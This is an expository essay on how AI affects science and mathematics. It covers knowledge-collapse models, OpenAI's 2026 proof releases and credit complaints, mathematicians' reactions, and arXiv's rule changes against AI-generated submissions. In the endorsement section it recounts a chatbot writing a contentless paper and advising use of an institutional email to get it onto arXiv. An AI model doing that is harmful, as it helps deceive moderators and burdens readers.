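Hao and colleagues think the main reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful. Questions with little data, such as how some natural phenomenon began, attract fewer AI studies. They found almost no link between how many AI studies a topic attracted and how popular or well funded it already was.

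The study's abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks" the volume of topics that scientists study by 4.63 percent, but this claims more than the study measured, which was the difference between papers that use AI and papers that don't. Since more than 99 percent of the papers don't use AI, science as a whole could still be as broad as before, or broader. The total range would shrink only if researchers gave up other topics to work on topics that suit AI. Comparing whole fields before and after AI adoption would test that more directly.

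The researchers also acknowledge that the study can't establish cause and effect. Productive scientists with large datasets may be more likely to adopt AI. The advantage in output persisted when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Other evidence points towards more variety. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, depending on how the authors use it. Individual papers can become more novel even as a field covers fewer topics. For example, a hundred teams could each combine AI with protein data in a new way while fewer people study organisms that have no such data. Kusumegi and colleagues find that users of language models cite a wider range of work, but this finding also concerns individual authors and doesn't establish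 whether a field as a whole becomes more varied.

### A loop that narrows what people know

AI could also narrow what people look for when they read. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulates a community in which AI makes common knowledge cheaper to obtain than rare knowledge. Peterson's "knowledge collapse" is a progressive narrowing of this kind, together with a growing belief that the neglected knowledge isn't worth seeking. The simulation works as follows:

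1. The truth is a bell-shaped distribution, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails.
2. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. The full-price sample represents something like research in an archive, and the AI sample something like a short summary.
3. The 100 most recent samples determine what the public believes the distribution to be.
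4. People profit when their sample brings public belief closer to the truth. They use the results of earlier rounds to estimate which kind of sample is worth more.
5. Every ten rounds a new generation takes over. It assumes that current public belief covers everything there is to know, and both kinds of sample now come from that possibly narrower range.

In the default version, AI samples come from within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean, which leaves out more than 40 percent of the true distribution. Peterson measures the gap between public belief and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the results were:

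| Discount on AI samples | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.40 |

Peterson summarises the effect of the 20 percent discount as public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. (For the 50 percent discount the paper gives 3.2 times, but the distances imply about 4.4.)

This can happen without any AI model degrading. In the simulation, nobody retrains the AI on its own output. The AI always returns the middle of what people take to be the full range, but their idea of that range shrinks. Replacing the AI with an older version would therefore not help if people could still easily get answers from the middle and relied on them.

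The loop depends on several conditions:

- **New generations.** Without them, the tails get thinner but public belief then stays stable. With them, the damage builds up, and it matters little whether a generation lasts 3 rounds or 20.
- **Slow learning.** When most people neglect rare knowledge, it becomes more valuable to anyone who finds it. If people notice this quickly, more of them pay full price and the narrowing is smaller.
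- **A narrow AI.** If AI samples cover two standard deviations on each side of the mean, the effect is minimal.

Peterson chose the settings for illustration instead of estimating them, so the figure of 2.3 is not a forecast. Some settings make the result too mild and others make it too severe. Getting an answer from a chatbot takes far less than 80 percent of the effort of a day in an archive, and the narrowing gets worse as AI saves more effort. But the simulated AI can never produce anything outside the middle, while current models can describe unusual methods if someone asks. The simulated public also gives every sample equal weight, whereas scientists trust some sources more than others.

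People may also learn less if everyone uses the same AI. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, analyses systems that pool people's beliefs. In its model, systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, but if one global system replaces them, people learn less about at least one aspect of the world.

### When AI answers replace learning

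In Peterson's simulation, people still learn, but from a narrower source. In practice, they may also learn less altogether. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first when they used AI, while their expertise gradually declined. It also cites studies in which carefully designed AI teaching tools helped people learn, so the effect depends on how people use AI.

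Fewer people may also learn research on the job. Hao and colleagues found that research teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. The juniors who used AI were more likely to go on to lead projects. But a field with fewer junior scientists may eventually have fewer experts to referee its papers.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats a society's ability to check AI output as a public good. Everyone benefits when many people can spot errors and train others. Someone who stops practising loses their own skill but bears only a small part of the harm to society, so people practise less than would be best for everyone.

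Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, work out what could follow from such an incentive. Their model has four main assumptions:

- Good decisions need both general knowledge, which people share, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, has to understand the disease as well as the patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless on its own.
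- A person's effort produces both kinds at once. Someone who works out a difficult case also adds a little to what everyone knows.
- People choose their effort for the benefit to themselves and ignore that small contribution.
- AI gives advice about the particular case, but adds nothing to general knowledge.

The more accurate the AI, the less people gain from their own effort, so they make less of it. Each decision may improve, but general knowledge receives fewer contributions. It also goes out of date, because the world changes. If $X_t$ is the stock of general knowledge in period $t$ and $e_t$ is each person's effort, the stock in the next period is

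$$X_{t+1}=\left[\Sigma^2+\frac{1}{X_t+\lambda I e_t}\right]^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, $\lambda$ is how much general knowledge their effort yields, and $\Sigma^2$ is how quickly the world changes.

Whether the stock can fall to zero depends on how strongly people respond to incentives, which is represented in the model by an elasticity, $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, a 10 percent fall in the benefit of effort reduces effort by 10 percent. If $\varepsilon$ is 4, the same fall reduces effort by about 34 percent.

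When the stock of general knowledge, $X$, is small, people's effort is roughly proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$, while the effort needed to maintain the stock is proportional to $X^2$. The stock therefore recovers if the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is below 4 and shrinks further if it is above 4. For example, if the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of its previous level. People's actual effort falls to half if $\varepsilon$ is 2, so the stock recovers, but to an eighth if $\varepsilon$ is 6, so the stock keeps shrinking.

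This leads to different outcomes:

| | Elasticity below 4 | Elasticity above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy below a threshold | General knowledge settles above zero | It settles above zero if it starts high enough, and otherwise falls to zero |
| AI accuracy above the threshold | No threshold exists, but the level keeps falling as accuracy rises | It falls to zero from any starting point |

The AI doesn't degrade here either. Its accuracy is fixed in the basic model, and it keeps giving good advice about particular cases even as general knowledge disappears. The advice becomes worthless because people no longer know enough to use it.

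More accurate AI can therefore make people better off up to a point and worse off beyond it. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could make AI advice less precise. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator could first suspend the advice for a time. In their model, pooling human knowledge more effectively always helps.

### Objections to the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, agree that people have too little incentive to contribute to shared knowledge, but think that collapse is far from certain. Their most important objection is that the result depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. It probably varies between professions. Doctors and engineers have licences, legal liability and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when AI gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues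 themselves mention medical training as making effort less elastic.

The number 4 also depends on the model's exact form. In one extension, contributions to general knowledge fall less sharply when people reduce their effort. If they fall only with the square root of effort, the elasticity must exceed 8 before collapse becomes possible from a low starting point.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model assumes identical generations that replace one another without overlapping, and people who all want the same things. In reality, a few people who enjoy teaching or research may preserve general knowledge after most others stop contributing. Whether a few are enough depends on how much they can pass on, which can't be determined from the basic model.

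The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT came out, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms. This fits the model, because a programmer who asks a chatbot leaves no public answer for others. But Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats or company websites. They suggest comparing teams that get AI assistants at different times, and tracking how much each person contributes and how many people stop contributing.

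They also propose a less informative test, which is whether AI advice gets worse as shared knowledge declines. They expect that it will, and say that the model's most distinctive prediction would fail if it didn't. The worry is reasonable for real AI systems, which learn from what people write. But the basic model holds the AI's accuracy fixed, so steady or improving AI advice wouldn't refute that model.

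More generally, Kallel and El Louadi point out that people have long feared that new tools, from writing to the printing press, would weaken the mind, and have adapted each time. They concede that this comparison has limits, since AI can replace the reasoning itself, while earlier tools mostly stored or spread its results. They also argue that the model treats the kinds of knowledge as fixed, although people may develop new skills, such as judging what a machine produces.

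Their objection to the proposed remedy is stronger. No company wants to make its own product less accurate, and a country that did so alone would fall behind. The objection doesn't apply to the other remedy, better sharing of human knowledge, which Kallel and El Louadi also favour.

Finally, they dispute the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, citing the protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold as a counterexample. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in another extension, where AI makes a fixed contribution of its own. They name formal proof checking as a field where AI can produce something new. With this contribution, general knowledge never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. The disagreement is about whether AI's contribution stays fixed. If it grows quickly enough as models improve, it could outweigh the lost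 human effort. The many theorems that AI proved in 2026 make that outcome more plausible for mathematics, although a correct proof adds little to what people know until someone understands it.

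## Correct proofs that few people understand

A mathematician can safely use a theorem knowing only that a correct proof exists. But most mathematicians also want to learn from a proof why the theorem is true, whether the method works on other problems, and how the result fits with what they already know.

For example, the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof checks that the formula still holds after each new term, because $n^2+(2n+1)=(n+1)^2$. This proves the formula but doesn't show where it comes from. Another proof starts with a single dot and wraps an L-shaped strip of dots around it, then another around that. The strips contain 3, 5 and 7 dots, and each turns a square into the next larger square, which shows why the odd numbers add up to a square. The method also works in three dimensions, where layers of 1, 7, 19 and 37 small cubes form a cube of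 64.

In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) argues that most mathematics papers matter because they explain why their authors chose a problem and an angle on it, which steps keep the result from being stronger, and which steps others could reuse. When Lehalle discussed two of his own papers with referees and editors, nobody questioned the proofs. They talked about whether to split one paper in two and which branch of mathematics' language to use in the other.

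Lehalle points out that mathematicians singled out the famous Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, partly because they expected to learn a great deal while working toward a solution. If an AI system supplies only the solution, they miss what they would have learned along the way.

### Wrong proofs and unread proofs

A plausible wrong proof wastes experts' time. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are completely correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one and might still miss it. Using the papers without reading them would also be risky. If a new proof relied on 50 of them and their errors were independent, the chance that all 50 were correct would be only about 60 percent.

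Papers by people contain errors as well, but Kontorovich says that readers learn to judge them by signs such as how the author handles awkward cases. Those signs are much less useful when a single system writes everything in the same style. He would prefer a system that produced only ten papers a year, each with a formal proof and a statement he could read for himself. (He advises the organisation that develops Lean.)

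Formal proof solves this problem, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the result. A question in set theory about the Partition Principle has both an unsuccessful proof and a machine-checked one. The set theorist Asaf Karagila explains the principle in *On the Partition Principle*. Suppose a rule assigns a member of set A to each member of set B, and every member of A is assigned at least once. According to the principle, another rule can then assign a different member of B to each member of A. This follows from the axiom of choice, which lets one pick, for each member of A, one of the members of B it was assigned to. Set theorists wanted to know whether the axiom also follows from the principle.

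In 2020 two researchers posted a paper claiming that it does not. In *Flow and the Partition Principle*, Karagila describes spending two weeks reading the paper carefully. It did not settle the question, which remained open. In October 2026 OpenAI released a preprint with the same conclusion and a Lean proof. Karagila (2026) writes in *Blog posts from 2026* that he has not read the Lean proof and does not intend to.

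An expert spent two weeks on the unsuccessful paper. The Lean proof took none of his time, but he didn't learn anything from it either. Few people would read Lean code for insight, so the most important thing is for someone to turn it into an argument that others want to read.

### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

Tao argues in his August 2026 essay that mathematics is moving from an era of "proof scarcity" to one of "proof abundance". Journals, prizes and hiring rules date from the era of scarcity, when a mathematician who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, trained students in it and explained it to colleagues. Universities could therefore reward solutions and get the techniques, training and explanations as well. AI systems can produce solutions without these, so the number of solved problems becomes a poor measure of progress.

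The backlogs he predicts would form at four points:

| Bottleneck | What piles up | How much AI can help |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proofs that nobody has checked | A great deal, if a proof assistant can check them |
| Write-up | Checked proofs with no readable account | Increasingly, though results so far are mixed |
| Peer review | Readable papers waiting for volunteer referees | Partly, by filtering out weak submissions |
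| Absorption into the field | Published results that nobody has connected to the rest of the theory | Least of all |

A Mathlib maintainer quoted on the link blog skybrian-links reports that an OpenAI model wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Mathlib's 2.3 million lines took nine years, so the model wrote about 80 times as fast. The maintainer calls some of the model's code horrible, but it did prove very hard theorems.

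The second, subtler bottleneck is that AI-written proofs, Tao finds, often explain trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly. Better writing might not fully solve this. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave traces of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. An AI system can polish the traces away, so that the hard step looks as easy as the routine ones. Tao learned much from struggling through the difficult papers of the mathematician Jean Bourgain.

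An invented example shows why the last bottleneck matters most. Suppose that AI speeds up the early stages in a field but not the last one:

| Results per year | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 100 | 1,000 |
| Verified | 100 | 1,000 |
| Written up readably | 80 | 400 |
| Refereed and published | 60 | 100 |
| Absorbed into the field | 20 | 20 |

If a field proves 1,000 results instead of 100 but its researchers still have time to absorb only 20, they gain as long as they can pick out the 20 most useful. They lose if they can't tell which results are worth their time, or if sorting through them all leaves time to absorb only ten.

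### Ten results in August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an unreleased model had found. Some solved famous problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers describes one, about "non-sofic" groups, as among the most important unsolved problems in group theory. Another was a result in Ramsey theory that he hadn't necessarily expected to see in his lifetime.

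OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. People at OpenAI prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean certificate for each result. The company also released the model's narration of how it reached each solution. These ten results were selected successes. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said that the company had tried other major problems and failed.

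*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* gives Yuen's first reaction to OpenAI's proof about two players who share a quantum system and must win many copies of a game at once. Yuen had proved in 2016 that their chance of winning every copy falls at a polynomial rate as the number of copies grows, and had long wanted to prove that it falls exponentially, as OpenAI's proof does. He presumed that the proof was correct because of its Lean certificate, but said he would need time to digest it. He found the model's narration interesting but opaque.

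#### What the audit found

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 written assessments of the ten results. It found that further checking had confirmed no error in any main result. However, the assessments vary in depth, and several reviewers accepted some steps without rederiving them. The audit is also not independent, because Sienicki and Sienicki organised the review project, wrote some of the assessments and used AI to help prepare the article.

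| Result | What reviewers reported | What other researchers did next |
|---|---|---|
| Some groups are not sofic | No error found | Two papers used the same mechanism to construct new examples |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture is false | No error found, but only one assessment | One researcher, with AI help, found a separate counterexample |
| Quantum parallel repetition | One objection, later withdrawn | None listed |
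| Closest vector problem (lattices) | No error found; some calculations are very brief | One researcher proved a stronger theorem |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | No confirmed error, but one reviewer could not fully verify the argument | One researcher, with AI help, worked on a related question |

The Ehrhart result comes closest to a proof that is certain but hard to understand. It has a Lean certificate, so the theorem is true if the formal statement is right. But one expert reviewer couldn't follow the written argument all the way through, and asked for major revisions because the manuscript covered several steps in the analysis too briefly.

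The withdrawn objection came from a human reviewer who mistakenly thought that a formula in the quantum proof used the probability of success where it needed the probability of failure. The manuscript was correct, but software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar over a symbol, which reversed its meaning.

The follow-up papers are the best evidence that people understood some of the results. Within six weeks, mathematicians had understood the non-sofic construction well enough to build new groups with it. This was easier because the construction combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, also co-wrote one of the follow-ups.

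#### Complaints about credit

Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports two complaints about attribution. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the proof about packing spheres in many dimensions depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-authored. OpenAI had presented the argument as its own, and Miller accused the company of effectively plagiarising his research.

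Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge group theorist who wrote one of the follow-up papers, objected to the claim in OpenAI's announcement that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. The two earlier papers behind the non-sofic construction had made progress in that time. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier papers' ideas in OpenAI's paper, and he blamed the company's publicity.

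OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement. A spokesperson said the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

Missing credit also makes a result harder to understand. A reader who knows that the sphere-packing argument comes from a 2016 paper can look up what it was originally for and where else it applies. Lean can't detect missing credit, because a proof is just as valid without its references.

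### 372 results in October

The October release was much larger. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI says the papers fully solve 63 percent of the problems and solve special cases of another 27 percent. The company had tried about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on roughly 9 percent of them. It published a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten.

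Lean covered a smaller share of this release than of the one in August. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had formalised the main result of 300 of the 719 manuscripts, or about 42 percent. Within two days it had revised more than a dozen manuscripts and removed three because of a sign error. The small number of early corrections is encouraging, but hardly anyone had read the papers yet.

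When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The missing check matters less for the best-known result, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function.

Other results are harder to judge on their own. One is a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release, so a reader checking it by hand would have to work through three new papers.

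#### How mathematicians reacted

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses in the first days after OpenAI released the proofs. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems, thought it would take months to check and digest them. His quick look suggested that the write-ups varied wildly in quality. He compared the release to a tsunami and argued that open problems are a resource that gives mathematicians long-term goals. He also complained that OpenAI hadn't shared its failure rate, though it did publish figures on how many problems it had attempted.

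Roman Sauer was stunned for a different reason. OpenAI's model had used his favourite trick, along with two papers that applied it, to solve two problems that he considered extremely far apart. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer concluded that mathematicians should greatly broaden their view of what they do. His response shows how an expert can learn from such a proof almost at once if it uses a familiar method.

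By mid-November the shock had worn off. Karagila wrote that most people he had talked to, inside and outside set theory, were in no rush to read the papers. Some were debating whether they needed to decipher the results at all or should move on. This is one mathematician's impression, and he was angry about the release. Set theory was also relatively unaffected, so specialists in other fields may have had more reason to read the papers.

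Waiting to read a long proof can be sensible. The paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, and its main theorem became redundant six weeks after its release, when Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis appeared. The method may still be useful, but anyone who had read the paper only for the theorem would have wasted their time.

People were much quicker to work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. Alpöge had released a four-page note and no paper, because he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Fukui reports that within five days, a rewrite had cut the 17 million lines of Lean to about 113,000. Fukui also describes a public collaboration that three mathematicians proposed, partly to produce a proof that people could read, and a 265-page guide that left thirteen of the facts it needed unproved. Fukui calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is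 true and understanding why an "understanding debt". Mathematicians have begun to close that gap for the most famous problem in their field, but they can't give the same effort to hundreds of results at once.

### Rules for people who use AI

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published in June 2026, accepts that mathematicians will use AI and sets standards for how they should do so. It came out of a workshop in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Tao discusses four of its 23 recommendations:

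- disclose the use of AI and other automated tools;
- make reviewing easier, with precise references and formal proofs where feasible;
- keep credit and responsibility with people;
- try hard to find and credit the sources of an idea, and state openly where this was not possible.

The August release met the first recommendation and supplied formal proofs for all ten results, but it did not give enough credit. It also exposed a disagreement about authorship. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, but argued that it would be misleading to name people as authors of work that a machine had produced. To Wilton, the absence of named authors in October suggested that mathematics is no longer a human activity.

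The declaration addresses mathematicians, their organisations, non-profit funders and policymakers. No rule requires AI companies to follow it, but OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes some voluntary steps. The company consulted an independent advisory group before the October release, promised to improve its citations and explanations, and said it would fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

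Tao goes further than the recommendations he quotes. His rule of thumb is that authors should be able to give an expert-level talk on a result, and he would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has accepted it. Alpöge's proof would have failed this test on the day he released it. But if he had withheld it until he could explain it, nobody else could have shortened it or started to write a guide. The rule therefore works better for deciding what a journal should publish than for deciding what people should make public.

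### The case for refusing AI

Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, argues that mathematicians should not use AI at all. About 150 mathematicians responded to the first draft, which Weinreich wrote in the summer, before the October release. Their responses led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members by late September.

The central argument is that mathematicians value the practice of solving problems more than the solutions. A paper shows that its author has worked through a piece of mathematics and understands it completely. Writing is essential to that understanding, because people understand their own papers far better than those they only read or referee. A paper written by a machine no longer shows that anyone understands the mathematics in it.

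Weinreich also doubts that mathematicians will be content to digest machine proofs, since checking large numbers of them sounds boring. AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a century-old claim about polynomials. Tao published an explanation of where the counterexample might have come from, but disclosed that AI had generated the ideas in the explanation too. Weinreich compares people in this position to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

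The non-sofic groups are partial evidence against this argument, because mathematicians learned a method from an AI system's proof and used it to construct something new. But they did so by writing their own papers, which fits Weinreich's view that people learn by writing. Karagila's report that colleagues were in no hurry to read the October papers also fits the prediction about boredom.

A refusal by mathematicians would not have stopped either release, because OpenAI produced both with its own model and staff. Aaronson also objects to the association's complaint that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". He imagines G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent Hardy unexpected formulas. He believes people who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, some practical.

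One of Weinreich's proposals would be useful even to mathematicians who accept AI. Under it, anyone who could show that they understand a paper as well as an author does could claim co-ownership of it, even years after publication. This would reward the people who explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, who get little credit under the present system. It would also be slow, because explaining one paper in full often takes an entire graduate course, by Weinreich's estimate.

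### Formal proof and the work of referees

Others see formal proof as an opportunity. Lehalle quotes a 2018 talk by the mathematician André Joyal, who looked forward to authors submitting papers with machine-checked proofs. Referees would then only have to decide whether a result was interesting, which Joyal thought a better use of their time.

Fukui makes a similar argument using the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof people certified within a day without a referee. In his view, human judgement shifts to before the proof, when experts settle the formal statement, and after it, when people try to understand the argument. He limits this claim to famous problems, because most papers have no formal statement that experts agreed on in advance.

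Proof-checking software can also have flaws. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits exploited a flaw to make Lean accept a tiny fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose real proof is famously long. A list of the fake proof's axioms revealed an extra one, which meant that users also had to trust Lean's compiler. Lean's developers responded quickly, but such flaws are a good reason to inspect a proof's axioms and run independent checkers.

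The August release partly supports Joyal's hope. Several reviewers still checked the arguments even though formal proofs were available, but others turned to questions that can't be settled in Lean. Three assessments of a result about computing with arithmetic circuits found no error, and their main reservations were about how much of the method was new and who deserved credit for it.

In October, hundreds of manuscripts arrived with their main result already formalised. This should have saved a lot of checking, but Karagila found little eagerness to read them. A formal proof can save a referee time, but the referee must still want to read someone else's theorem. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg reject the idea that language models are a neutral tool that would let mathematicians carry on as before. The October release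 supports their view, because the existing system did not absorb the results even though they were easier to check.

### What people have lost so far

None of this is model collapse. OpenAI's models solved far more problems in October than in August, and checked proofs are good training data for later models. Any harm the releases did was to people's understanding, attention or training.

There is little direct evidence of lost understanding. Mathematicians have already learned from some of the new proofs. Many of the October results were still unread after a month, but mathematicians often take years to absorb a major proof by a person too. Fukui recalls that Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Mathematicians accepted it only after other teams had spent years writing long explanations.

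The evidence on attention is somewhat stronger. Lehalle, citing the editors of *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*, reports that automated submissions have overwhelmed several journals so badly that they stopped evaluating new manuscripts. Authors who send sound work to such a journal have to wait or go elsewhere. But these submissions include wrong and redundant papers, so it is unclear how much of the burden comes from correct proofs. OpenAI put its October results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so they took up no journal referees' time.

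Mathematicians worry most about the loss of training. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that experts expect the upheaval to affect graduate students most. In a reaction that Proofs and Prompts collected, Henry Bradford feared that bright young people may no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. According to Weinreich, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, stopped taking graduate students because he could not guarantee them a research career. That is one person's decision, and it will take years to see whether fewer people train as mathematicians.

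Mathematicians might also share less. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning, after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, that people may now have reason to keep promising research directions to themselves. This is still a prediction, and any effect would be hard to measure because nobody can count the ideas that people choose not to publish.

Tao's rule about expert talks could be used to measure understanding better. In two years, someone could take a random sample of the October results and count how many of the proofs at least one person unconnected with OpenAI can explain to other experts. They could do the same for results of similar importance that people proved before 2026. If the share were much lower for the machine results, that would be good evidence that the field was gaining theorems faster than it could understand them.

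## How preprint servers and journals have responded

OpenAI put its October results on GitHub, where nobody had to screen them. A paper sent to a preprint server or a journal takes up someone's time before any reader sees it. arXiv changed its rules four times within a year, mainly to save that time:

| From | New rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Reviews and position papers in computer science need proof of acceptance after peer review | Hundreds of thin review articles a month |
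| December 2025 (mathematics), January 2026 (all fields) | A university email address no longer qualifies a new author to submit | Fraudulent papers from newcomers, many of them AI-generated |
| May 2026 | One-year ban for clear evidence of unchecked AI text | If authors didn't check the text, readers can't trust the paper |
| October 2026 | Two new submissions per person per month | More papers than volunteers can screen |

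### Why a quick look stopped working

arXiv's moderators are volunteer experts who check that a paper belongs on the site, but don't referee it. Feder, writing in Physics Today, reports that one former moderator spent about 30 seconds on each paper. That could be enough while weak papers looked weak. Singh (2025) interviewed arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, who calls the process "career review" as opposed to peer review. An experienced moderator could often tell at a glance whether an author knew the field's literature and methods.

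Chatbots have made a moderator's 30-second glance at a paper much less useful. Ginsparg told Singh that a bad paper's abstract and individual paragraphs may now look reasonable, and that moderators notice the missing steps only when they try to follow the argument. Moderators need about 330 hours to check 40,000 papers at 30 seconds each. If a quarter of the papers need 20 minutes each, those 10,000 papers alone would take about 3,300 hours.

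Ginsparg has therefore been building software to flag papers for a closer look. It examines features such as text density, the pattern of common words, and bullet-point structures typical of chatbots. Critics usually object that detectors misjudge people, especially those who use a chatbot only to correct their English, so Ginsparg's approach is to use the software for triage and leave the decision to a moderator.

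Suppose a preprint server receives 40,000 submissions a month, of which 4,000 are worthless, and a detector flags 80 percent of the worthless papers and 2 percent of the rest. It flags 3,200 worthless papers and 720 legitimate ones. Moderators then have 3,920 papers to read closely, about a tenth of the total. If the server instead rejected every flagged paper automatically, it would turn away 720 legitimate papers a month.

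Triage tools also go out of date. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that there are plenty of possible tools, but that testing and deploying them is hard because they stop working as AI improves and as users react to arXiv's measures.

### Peer review first

Since 31 October 2025, anyone posting a review article (a survey of existing research) or a position paper (an argument for an opinion) in arXiv's computer science section has had to show that a journal or conference accepted it after peer review. arXiv's announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025), describes this as an update to moderation practice. The Decoder explains that arXiv had never officially accepted these papers, though moderators could let them through. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those about the social effects of technology.

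According to 404 Media, arXiv complained that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". A language model can write such an article without any new research. bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, largely avoids this problem because it posts only research papers.

Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, objects that supporters of open science are unintentionally turning preprint servers into journals by requiring peer review before posting. The servers exist so that authors can decide when their work is ready to share, and this requirement takes that decision away. The delay also burdens newcomers, such as a student whose first paper is a survey of the field.

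arXiv's reply is that it can't do detailed quality checks itself and that moderators need their time for new research. The old practice wasn't kind to newcomers either. According to 404 Media, the exceptions went to reviews of academic interest by known researchers. An unknown author now has a slow but stated way in, where previously it depended on a moderator's discretion.

Authors at well-resourced universities can avoid the delay. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to post their reviews and position papers there and get a permanent identifier immediately.

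The rule also moves work from moderators to referees. A position paper can get the required acceptance from the NeurIPS position paper track, for example, where AI-generated text is also common. Referees have more time for each paper than moderators do, but they were already overloaded.

### Endorsement by an established author

arXiv has long required new authors to get an endorsement, but it used to give one automatically to almost anyone with an email address from a recognised institution. Ginsparg came to distrust this on a hike with his son, who asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. Within five minutes it had written a professional-looking paper without any technical content and recommended submitting it to arXiv. When his son asked whether a lack of expertise would be a problem, it advised registering with an institutional email. Singh points out that such addresses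 were always weak evidence, because alumni and hospital staff have them too.

arXiv tightened the rule for mathematics first. Under *Math Endorsement*, new authors get automatic endorsement only if they have an institutional email and have also claimed a paper that a co-author submitted earlier. Everyone else has to find an established arXiv author in the field who will endorse them. On 21 January 2026 arXiv ended endorsement by email address alone in all fields.

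Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones (2026) that the aim was mostly to discourage very junior, unskilled people from "sending some rubbish to arXiv". This fits Ginsparg's analysis, which attributed most of the surge to new submitters rather than to long-standing authors who had lowered their standards.

arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or see the paper, and to refuse if the author is unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field, but they don't have to check whether the paper is correct. Endorsement is enough to stop someone who has no contact with the field, but does little against a paper mill, whose customers may already include established authors.

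The endorsement rule is hardest on independent researchers. In *Open Letter* (2026), one of them complains that it disadvantages people without academic contacts and proposes a provisional route in which arXiv's staff would review the paper. According to the letter, arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions, even after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. This is one person's account, but the difficulty is real. arXiv suggests that people who don't know an endorser look for one among people who have written related papers, but also tells them not to email large numbers of people, so an outsider has to persuade one of a few strangers.

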